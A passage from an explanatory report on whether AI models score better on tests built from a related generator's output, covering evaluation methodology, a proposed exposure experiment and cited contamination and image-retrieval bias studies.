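This is weak evidence against an advantage, because the differences between pairs are very large. The extra lead on Practical tasks, calculated from the published task averages, is about 18 points for Microsoft's two Phi models and −12 points for Meta's two Llama models, though neither company's models helped write the test. With that much variation, an advantage of five points would not have stood out. The narrow interval around 0.77 does not reflect this variation between models.

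Averaging Grok and Gemini also hides how they differ. Grok scored about 15 points lower on the Practical tasks than on the Definition tasks, while Gemini scored about two points higher. The other six models scored eight points lower on average. Gemini could therefore have had an advantage that Grok's poor result cancelled out, although some of the other six differed from the average by even more.

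The comparison also requires the Definition tasks to be free of the advantage, and they may not be. Grok and Gemini selected the characters' behaviour for both types of task, and a Grok model chose between their versions. If they selected behaviour that related models interpret easily, the 5.88 points could include an advantage as well as real ability, and the comparison would not reveal it. The developers acknowledge that their analysis cannot rule out every such effect.

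### Training a model on a generator's pictures

The most direct way to find out whether exposure causes an advantage is to create it. Researchers would take one open model and train two copies on the same questions and answers. One copy would get pictures from a generator, G, and the other would get matching photographs. They would then test both on new pictures from G and from another generator, H. The scores might look like this:

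| Copy | New pictures from G | New pictures from H |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on G's pictures | 74 | 68 |
| Trained on photographs | 66 | 65 |

effect of exposure to G = (74 − 66) − (68 − 65) = 8 − 3 = 5 points

The copy trained on G's pictures is three points better even on H's pictures. Those three points could come from better training material or from traits that G and H share. The other five points are specific to G. VisionFoundry trained models on generated pictures but did not test them on new pictures from the same generator.

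Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) provide a pattern for such an experiment in *DyCodeEval*, their work on computer code. They trained three small models on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of a benchmark's problems, then tested them on the original problems and on new versions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had changed the story but kept the underlying task.

As the leaked share grew, scores on the original problems generally rose, but scores on the new versions did not. DeepSeek-Coder was an exception, doing worse with a 25% leak than with no leak. The table shows how often two of the models solved a problem in at least one of three attempts, before and after training on leaked problems.

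| Model | Original problems (%) | New versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22 → 82 | 17 → 13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35 → 88 | 31 → 24 |

This was item contamination, since the models trained on the test itself. In an exposure experiment, researchers would vary the share of G's pictures in the training data and exclude every test picture. If the advantage on new pictures from G grew with that share while scores on H's pictures stayed level, exposure to G's pictures would be the likely cause.

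A smaller experiment in CoEval shows why the untrained copy matters. Apartsin and Aperstein trained a small Qwen model to memorise 200 science questions. It then scored 100% on those and 74% on fresh ones, a gap of 26 points. Before this training, the model already had a gap of about 10 points because the fresh questions were harder, so memorisation explains only about 16 points.

Xu, Deng and colleagues ran part of the exposure experiment with images. They replaced a growing share of VSE's training photographs with Stable Diffusion XL pictures and kept the total number constant. They then measured how highly VSE ranked new pictures of each kind:

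relative difference = 2 × (score for photographs − score for generated pictures) / (sum of the two scores)

A negative result means that the model favours generated pictures. VSE's result started at about −10%. As the share of generated pictures grew, the result fell further and VSE became worse at finding the right photograph. Exposure to generated pictures strengthened this preference without making VSE better at matching images with text overall.

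The team also found a sign that the cause was not tied to particular scenes. They trained a version of VSE without the preference and compared how the two versions represented the same generated pictures. The change in representation was similar for pictures with very different content. When they reversed this change and applied it to photographs, the original VSE favoured the photographs, and the relative difference went from −10% to +18%.

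VSE searches for pictures rather than answering questions about them. The generated test pictures also came from the same generator as the training pictures, Stable Diffusion XL, so the stronger preference could be for that generator's pictures or for generated pictures in general. Testing the same trained copies on another generator's pictures would show how much of the preference is specific to Stable Diffusion XL.

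Even a complete experiment would show only that exposure can cause an advantage, and how large that advantage is for a given model and amount of training. It would not show that exposure explains the lead of a commercial model with undisclosed training data. The model's developer could test that by training two versions of the model, one with pictures from the developer's generator and one without.
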